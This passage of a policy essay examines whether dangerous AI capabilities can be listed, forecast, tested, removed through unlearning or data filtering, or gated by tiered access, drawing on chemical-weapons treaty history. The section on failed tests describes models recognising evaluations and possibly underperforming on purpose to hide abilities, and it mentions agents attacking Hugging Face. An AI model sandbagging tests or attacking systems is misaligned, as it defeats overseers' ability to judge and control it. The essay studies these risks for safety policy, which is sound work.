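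This is the best evidence that developers can foresee the level of a capability. But the method needs a test for the capability and some models that have already begun to pass it. A company can use it to predict that its next model will probably be much better at a known cyberattack exercise, but not to find out that it should have built an exercise for another capability.

The method may also work less well now that companies rely heavily on further training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on how well models can perform with a given amount of computing power, notes that further training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that appear suddenly and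 for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Ruan and colleagues made progress on the first kind. The second kind is a bigger problem for a list, because even an ability that develops slowly can be one that nobody thought to look for.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether capabilities improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable trends, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. On a test of common sense, for instance, scores rose and fell for one group's models but improved steadily for another's.

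These were ordinary tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning, so we can't infer much from the 39 per cent about what share of dangerous capabilities would be predictable. The result does show that a company can't assume a smooth trend for a task it hasn't checked. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may eventually solve much of the problem.

Some of the same researchers are more hopeful in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). They accept that careful scoring reduces the irregularities without eliminating them. But they point to evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities once they reach the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This seems to hold even when nobody could have foreseen the capabilities.

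That finding gives some support to OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as part of a threshold for general capability. A large improvement in perplexity could warn a regulator to expect new abilities of some sort. Comparing models from different companies would be harder because the companies train on different data. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model later gains from tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the claim that abilities emerge suddenly as contested.

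This dispute matters less for a list of hazards than the amount of argument suggests. All these studies measure how performance changes on tasks that somebody has already written down, and somebody has to think of those tasks whichever side is right. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most jumps, thresholds become easier to manage, because developers can see a dangerous level approaching. Otherwise, developers will need wider safety margins and more frequent tests.

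### What forecasters missed

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and people with a strong record of prediction when an AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. This capability belongs on almost any list of dangerous ones, and most participants expected it after 2030. When the institute and its partners then ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3, which was already on the market, matched such a team.

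The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached capabilities of this sort. The experts had correctly identified a capability that worried them, but were wrong by at least five years about when it would arrive.

Another of the institute's panels did no better on mathematics. In 2022 it was asked how likely an AI system was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The skilled forecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the AI experts at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such event doesn't prove that the forecasts were unreasonable, but the panels also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests. Most of their errors were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind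 for anybody planning safeguards.

Dangerous capabilities are hard to forecast partly because the available records are poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to predict when AI would reach certain milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that few records connected a model's capabilities to the resources used to build it, tests changed between versions, and many of the observations came from the same few sources. A curve fitted to such data may reflect changes in the tests as well as changes in the models.

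### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model in these skills and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision.

This is Anthropic's account of its own training, and outsiders can't easily check it. Developers train their models intensively to write and repair software, so an improvement in attacking software is much less surprising than it would be in a model trained for unrelated tasks. Even so, the account fits the argument that dangerous capabilities can appear as a by-product of training for useful work. A regulator who looked only at what Anthropic had set out to teach the model might not have expected it to get better at attacking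 software.

This kind of capability, cyber-offence, had been foreseen. It was on the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, and OpenAI was already tracking it. Testers had been looking for it, so they had exercises ready.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos Preview on two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

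The step counts show a smaller jump. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, about 38 per cent more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to nearly a third. This difference between the two measures fits the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues described, and a tester who had followed the step counts from one model to the next would have had some warning. But the owner of a real network would care much more about the completed attacks.

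The institute's simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The test did show that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it had access, which is useful to people who protect such networks.

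The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar in that the companies' lists already covered cyberattacks and the evasion of safeguards in general terms, but not the specific form the behaviour took.

These cases favour the people who want a short list. They had named the right kinds of danger in virology and cybersecurity years before models had the relevant capabilities, and the surprises were when models gained these capabilities and how strong they were. But the sample is biased because developers test for the dangers on their lists and so find those first, while an unlisted capability might go unnoticed for a long time. Broad entries also make foresight look better than it was. "Cyberattacks" covers so much that almost any harmful use of software would count as a successful prediction.

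### What a failed test means

A laboratory can check whether a sample contains plague by sequencing its DNA. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may lack it, but there are at least two other explanations that don't apply to a bacterium: the testers may have asked the wrong question, or the model may have detected the test and hidden the capability.

One reason tests can miss a capability is poor elicitation. Wei and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting improved large models' results on mathematical problems but did not help small models. Before researchers discovered this, the large models had been failing problems they could solve with such prompting.

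Tools can matter even more. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reran a published set of tests in which a model has to make a program crash. The best published score on one group of tasks was 5 per cent. Project Zero gave a model of the same generation a debugger, a way to run code, room to reason and repeated attempts, and the model scored 100 per cent. A regulator relying on the first result would have thought models were nearly useless for this work.

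Thorough elicitation takes a lot of work, and nobody can prove that it is complete. Users keep finding ways to improve a model after its release, so testers also have to estimate what users will later get it to do. A score from a rushed test is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of what the model can do.

The other explanation is that the model has recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges. Many tests are recognisable because their scenarios are artificially tidy, such as a fictional company with exactly one security hole.

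Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. A model might deliberately do badly, for example because its training has taught it that showing certain abilities leads to unwelcome changes. OpenAI lists this behaviour among the risks it is studying. It would be a particular problem for a system of thresholds, because more capable models would probably be better at hiding what they can do. Testers can make their exercises more realistic or look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings, but neither method is nearly as reliable as a DNA test.

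A made-up example shows how much the quality of a test matters. Suppose that experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and the model then fails the test for it. If the test would detect the capability 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 0.4 per cent. If the test would detect it only half the time, the chance is still about 18 per cent:

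(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

Most people would release the model in the first case, and many would hesitate in the second. Scientists can measure a laboratory test's detection rate by running it on samples known to contain the organism. AI testers have no equivalent collection of models known to have a hidden capability, apart from a few that researchers have deliberately trained to hide one, so they have to guess the detection rate.

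### From a score to a danger

When a model passes a test, its score doesn't show how much harm would follow. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to work this out for one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

He broke the scenario into stages and estimated each one: how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then asked what would happen if AI models passed two thresholds. A model would pass the first if, in a controlled trial, its help let an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza. It would pass the second if it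 could help write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

He estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent if nobody took new precautions. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, which he valued at roughly $100 billion and thought was enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

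Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent range for the chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the thresholds and 0.15 to 13 per cent after them, so the two ranges overlap. A perfect test of the model wouldn't narrow them much, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people want to cause one and how many of them the police would catch. A regulator who sets a threshold is therefore making a judgement about those people as well as about the model.

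The trial that Righetti describes would also be slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while companies improve their models from week to week. By the time the results arrive, a newer model has replaced the one tested. The paper suggests using completed trials to learn which cheaper tests best predict uplift, and running a new trial only when those tests give cause for concern. It adds that the best predictors for biology may differ from those for cyberattacks.

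This would help with frequent small updates. It would be less reliable for a model much better than any in the earlier trials, which is the case where a regulator would most want an answer.

### Classifying a model as a precaution

Developers have responded to these doubts by adopting precautionary rules, under which a model gets extra safeguards unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability. With a simple threshold, the safeguards are required only once tests establish that the model has the capability.

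Anthropic took this approach in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

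GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI later resolved its doubt about the model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it confirmed that it had. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before tightening its controls, its staff would have spent about three and a half weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls.

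One confirmed case doesn't show that the practice usually gets the answer right. OpenAI never announced a similar confirmation for ChatGPT agent, and a company that applies safeguards early may never find out whether it needed them. That uncertainty is tolerable when the safeguard is monitoring, which costs money but doesn't interfere with most useful work. It would be much harder to accept with a long delay or a ban.

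The approach could also become less useful as models improve. Developers will be able to rule out fewer capabilities, and eventually every leading model may count as High in every category. The classification would then no longer help decide which models needed the most attention. Developers would have to define higher levels, as OpenAI did with Critical, and would face the same uncertainty about those. For now, each company also decides how much doubt is enough to classify a model as High, and has commercial reasons to feel confident that its models are below that level.

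This kind of precaution still depends on a list. OpenAI had to define the Critical level before it could ask whether Astra had reached it. The precaution protects against capabilities that people can't measure well, but only if someone has already named them.

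## Can dangerous skills be separated from useful ones?

After naming a dangerous capability and finding it in a model, a developer still has to decide what to do about it. Removing the capability would be the most thorough response, but it can also damage useful capabilities that depend on the same knowledge or skills. This problem, called entanglement, is much worse in some subjects than in others.

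### Shared knowledge and shared skill

In virology, good and bad uses require mostly the same knowledge. A vaccine designer and a person planning an epidemic both need to know how a virus enters cells. But knowing how governments once built biological weapons does little to help design a vaccine, so an AI developer can hope to remove some of what an attacker needs and keep most of what a vaccine designer needs.

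In cybersecurity, dangerous and useful work mostly require the same skills. Programmers and attackers both look for flaws in software by reading the code, guessing where it might fail, and trying inputs that could make it fail. Their work differs only after they find a flaw, which the programmer repairs and the attacker uses to break in. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a type of memory error. A researcher building a defence and a hacking group might ask it in the same words.

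Virology relies more on specialised knowledge than hacking does, though the difference is one of degree. Troubleshooting a failed virology experiment also takes skill, and hackers need some specialised facts. Most experiments on separation have tried to remove knowledge, so they are better evidence about virology than about hacking.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would have been dangerous, so experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as the earlier steps in a process or the components of an attack.

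They also held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. The two models they tested did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute. But a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together, so the score doesn't show that the model could help someone make a weapon.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely WMDP scores follow general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics, medicine and so on, and combined the results into a single score for each model. They then compared the ranking on that score with the ranking on WMDP. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (They print the figures with a minus sign, because they count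 a low WMDP score as safer.)

These correlations for WMDP are high, but similar to those for ordinary tests. The combined score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the 12 tests, which implies that a typical test correlated with it at roughly 0.84, the square root of 0.71. A developer that only improves a model's general ability should therefore expect the model to know more about weapons too.

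A correlation between dangerous and useful skills doesn't show that they can't be separated. Ren and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, and larger models tend to know more about everything, so both kinds of skill could increase together even if they are separable. To find out whether hazardous knowledge can be removed without losing useful knowledge, somebody has to try removing it.

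### Removing knowledge after training

Li and colleagues tried to separate dangerous skills from useful ones through a form of "unlearning", which means changing a finished model to remove some of what it learned.

1. The researchers give the model two prompts, one describing it as a novice in a hazardous subject and the other as an expert. They record the activity inside the network each time and subtract one record from the other. The result is a direction that stands for not knowing the subject.
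2. They feed the model hazardous text and adjust its parameters so that its internal activity moves in that direction.
3. They feed it ordinary encyclopedia articles and penalise any change from the original model's activity.

The training minimises the sum of two errors:

total error = forgetting error + α × retention error

A larger α preserves more of the model's general knowledge but makes the hazardous knowledge harder to remove. The researchers tried the method on two models whose parameters anyone can download, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25%.

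| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| All general subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The overall loss was small, but both models lost essentially all their measured knowledge of virology, including introductory material that a medical student might need. The method separated virology from the rest of biology, but it removed harmless virology along with the dangerous kind. Yi-34B also lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in computer science. The researchers used very different values of α for the two models, so we can't conclude from this comparison that larger models lose more knowledge.

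The removal held up against some attacks. The researchers ran an automated search for strings of characters that would make the model answer a forbidden question. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. But they tried this with only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. When they trained another model on more cybersecurity text after unlearning, its WMDP score recovered. They therefore recommend unlearning for models that a company keeps on its own computers, and say that it doesn't prevent relearning in models that people can download.

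Newer methods have improved the trade-off. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that lowered WMDP scores in biology and cybersecurity more than RMU, the successor to Li and colleagues' method, and kept slightly more general knowledge. The experiments used Zephyr-7B and an even smaller model, so they don't show how well the method would work on a leading model.

The way researchers score these experiments is also a problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could get 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology could still do this. Zephyr-7B's lower score of 29 per cent may therefore mean that unlearning had disrupted its handling of the whole topic, and that kind of damage might be easier to repair than a lack of knowledge.

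### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce a model ignorant of hazardous biology by filtering its training data. They made a list of keywords from papers on the subject and checked every document in the training collection against it. In the stricter version, they discarded any document with two or more keywords, which removed about 8 per cent of the collection. In another version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text.

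The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP designed to defeat guessing tricks. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss outside biology. Their test of harmless biology was less demanding, because it used school and college biology exams and left out virology, which overlapped too much with WMDP. So the experiment can't show whether a filter could keep the virology that a doctor needs while removing what an attacker needs.

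Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a program to label individual tokens, the short fragments of text a model learns from, and blocked the model from learning the ones labelled unwanted. Their models were too small to have any dangerous skills worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

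After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got bigger, which is encouraging because most safeguards seem to get harder to maintain as models improve.

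Rathi and Radford also addressed the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But medicine may be an unusually easy subject to filter out, because journals and libraries have long separated medical writing from biological writing. No such tradition exists for separating virology that helps defenders from virology that helps attackers.

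Filtering lasts longer than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 further steps of training on hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But a later estimate put the computing cost of undoing the filtering at under $100 for anyone who already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting that text could be harder, and might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

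A person can also give the model the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. The same would apply to a model with a search engine. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, made this harder and worked well in combination with filtering. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood further training combined with such a passage.

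That weakness is less worrying than it sounds, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. It matters more if the hard part is understanding the passage or applying it to a failed experiment, because a filter removes facts but leaves most of the model's ability to reason about facts it is given.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Developers of specialised biological models already use filtering. Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world, was trained without genomes from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This excluded every virus that infects people. The choice was sensible because the developers could still include genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria.

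Other researchers have trained Evo 2 further on the viral genomes excluded from its original training data, and improved some of the capabilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much the exclusion had achieved before this further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes three tests for such models: how well they predict viral sequences, how well they predict the effects of mutations, and whether their internal activity contains information about virulence.

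*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for a different type of model. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested the models on viral and non-viral proteins.

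In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The researchers ranked the mutations by these predictions and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. The filter therefore blocked nearly two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement on non-viral proteins.

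The separation was about as clean as anyone could hope for, but it was uneven. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so finding it would be less of an obstacle than for O'Brien and colleagues' language models.

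Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each type and size, and they measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to do harm. But when they removed only some viral families from the training data, the model mostly did worse on those families and about as well as before on others. Controlling the data for a particular family might therefore work, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels assume, provided the data isn't already public.

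A filtered model resembles a weakened strain that officials have excluded from the select agent list, because both have lost a dangerous property and kept something useful. But officials want evidence that a strain won't easily become virulent again, and a protein model whose dangerous skills anybody could restore for $80 would probably fail that test. Also, no inspector checks on someone who downloads a model and retrains it at home. The comparison works better for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer controls any further training.

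### Finding software flaws

There is less evidence on cybersecurity, and it suggests that dangerous skills are harder to separate from useful ones there. The losses in computer security and computer science after unlearning suggest that the method couldn't separate attack skills from defensive ones. Li and colleagues expected this because they thought most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, whereas some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack. They argued that their biology questions were therefore the better guide to what developers should remove.

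About two-thirds of their cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing attacks. Many require the model to read code or interpret the data that computers send each other. A model that couldn't answer them would also be less useful to someone repairing software. Attack and repair share these skills, and removing facts from a model doesn't remove them cleanly.

Filtering has a similar limit. A developer could leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary software, including examples of bugs and their fixes. If Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements, as Anthropic says, a filter for hacking manuals wouldn't have prevented it. None of the experiments described here tested the most important case, a model that is excellent at writing and repairing software but poor at finding ways to attack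 it. Such a model may be impossible, since repairing a flaw usually requires finding it first.

### Different access for different users

A developer that can't remove a skill from a model can still limit who uses that skill. In September 2026 Anthropic was offering one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for different users. That month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said it would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

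The idea predates these products. Li and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers give most people a model that has been through unlearning and give approved researchers the original. They saw this as an answer to the worry that removing knowledge would hurt defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variation in which everyone uses the same filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a database of the missing facts. This takes advantage of the model's ability to use facts it is given, which attackers can also exploit.

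Training a separate model for each type of user would be expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose building one model with removable parts. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is the sum of the core's output and that of whichever modules are switched on:

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

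Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge should then end up in the module. The developer can switch the module on for a virologist and off for everyone else.

The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with four such modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data, and the model kept nearly all its general ability. A single training run replaced five, one for the general model and one for each of the four specialists. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module made more difference the larger the model was.

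They also tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The removal held up better than unlearning did, but they used only about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and the core on a large collection of ordinary code. Switching the module off would remove knowledge gained from the papers, but probably not any skill at spotting errors that the model had gained from the code.

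Where a skill can't be put in a module, the company has to judge requests and the people making them. Irregular lists five possible responses to a doubtful request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it once the user has given some proof of who they are, refuse and monitor, or just refuse. It suggests asking for more proof as requests get more technical, because anyone can find basic techniques in a textbook, and most people who need expert ones work for organisations that can vouch for them. The company might also consider a flaw's age, refusing to write an attack on one that became public yesterday but helping with one from several years ago that most people have already repaired.

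### The cost of a filter

Sorting malicious requests from honest ones is harder than it looks when almost everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000,000 requests about biology and 10 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones.

- Malicious requests stopped: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Legitimate requests stopped: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

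The filter stops nearly every malicious request, but only about one in a thousand of the requests it stops is malicious. Improving its detection of malicious requests would hardly help, because it could catch at most 0.1 more of them. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would let through about 9,000 more legitimate requests.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how long each one delays a scientist and which scientists are delayed. If each delay lasts ten minutes, the total is about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That seems worth accepting to make a pandemic less likely, but the delays would fall mostly on virologists. A filter for dangerous virology would seldom flag a question about photosynthesis, and if virologists sent 20,000 of the million requests, it might stop nearly half of theirs. Their work on vaccines and treatments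 would also do the most to limit an epidemic.

The 99 per cent figure is also optimistic, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who rephrased a question 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also break a task into harmless-looking pieces, as Irregular points out. Monitoring whole accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, would make repeated attempts easier to spot.

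Checking users' identities can further reduce the number of legitimate requests that are stopped. If 80 per cent of the 10,000 wrongly stopped requests came from people the company had already verified, it could let those through and leave only 2,000 for closer examination. This helps established researchers the most, because students, independent programmers and scientists in countries with few recognised institutions may be just as honest but would find it harder to prove.

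### An answer or a concession?

Even with tiered access, the entanglement argument still holds as a claim about models. Companies restrict Astra's advanced cyber skills to certain people because they don't know how to remove those skills without losing useful ones. If they knew how, they would have less reason to check who is using them. Modules are a partial exception, because switching one off removes most of the dangerous knowledge itself.

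But tiered access is a good answer to the argument that listing dangerous capabilities wouldn't work. Listing a capability can trigger checks on users, as listing plague does, without anyone having to remove the capability. Tiered access also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that harm depends on context, because a user's identity and past behaviour are part of the context, and a company can collect information about both.

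Tiered access has limits that the comparison with plague tends to obscure. A laboratory registers once for a small number of biological agents, whereas an AI company may have to make decisions about millions of users. Tiered access also works only while the company controls the model, and the company loses that control once anyone can download the parameters or a thief has copied them. And checking users doesn't prevent harm that a model causes on its own, as when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

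### Which domains allow separation

Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps explain why some subjects separate better than others. They used their method to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B, one at a time, and each time tested a neighbouring subject that they wanted to keep. Removing physics lowered the model's mathematics score by only about one point. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score by nine points, and removing law lowered its jurisprudence score by 39. The damage depended on how much the two subjects had in common, and jurisprudence is almost the same subject as law.

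By that standard, separation should work best for specialised facts that appear in few documents and that few honest users need, such as the details of old weapons programmes. Nuclear physics is promising too, since Roland and colleagues managed to put much of it in a module, though their model was far too small to help anyone build a bomb. For a model that stays on its developer's computers, filtering or removable modules could take out such knowledge with little loss to most users.

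Dangerous skills can be partly separated from useful ones in virology. Developers can remove most of a model's knowledge of virology and keep the rest of its biology, which is fine for people who never ask about viruses. They can't yet remove only the dangerous part, so virologists need some form of special access. Chemistry may be similar, but there is less evidence. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but didn't try to remove the knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Separation works well at first in specialised biological models, but if a model can be downloaded, someone can undo the separation for little money.

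Dangerous and useful skills largely can't be separated when it comes to finding software flaws, which leaves access controls as the main option. Separation probably fails for persuasion as well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data suits precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Persuasion seems closer to a tendency, because a model could learn it from any good essay, advertisement or letter of complaint. The automation of AI research may be the hardest case. The dangerous capability is the useful one working faster, so the two can't be separated, and the company most likely to use it would also be the one checking the users.

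## Rules that do not depend on a complete list

Filters, removable modules and checks on users all guard against dangers that somebody has already named. To cover the rest, lawmakers can add a general clause to a list, regulate every model above a certain size, define the harm instead of its cause, or make developers argue that their systems are safe. Under each option, somebody still has to make the judgement that a list would have settled in advance.

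### A ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but its ban doesn't depend on them. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The OPCW, which administers the treaty, calls this the general purpose criterion in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* For example, chlorine is not in any of the schedules, and a water company may keep tonnes of it, but chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon.

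The schedules have the narrower purpose of identifying the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) says that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the treaty's drafters wanted to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet developed.

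In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second incident that June killed a woman. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Using it as a weapon broke the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it was in none of the treaty's schedules of listed chemicals.

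The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning was added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals 27 months after the attack. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into reports of Novichok agents in 2011 but couldn't verify them. After Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment. Russia objected and proposed its own, and the member states adopted versions of both in November 2019. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, they brought the Novichok agents under the treaty's strictest restrictions and declaration requirements.

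The two proposals show how hard it is to decide how broad an entry should be. The American, Canadian and Dutch one described families of molecules with four variable parts. Two of the parts could each take 880 forms, and the other two could combine in 386,760 ways:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion possible molecules

That figure leaves out ring-shaped variants and salts. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Critics of the broad version pointed out that it might include chemicals that weren't very toxic, but someone could easily get around a list of seven by making a small change to the molecule.

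In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted Novichok. Its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. The general ban covered it, but the list did not, even though the list included hundreds of billions of molecules.

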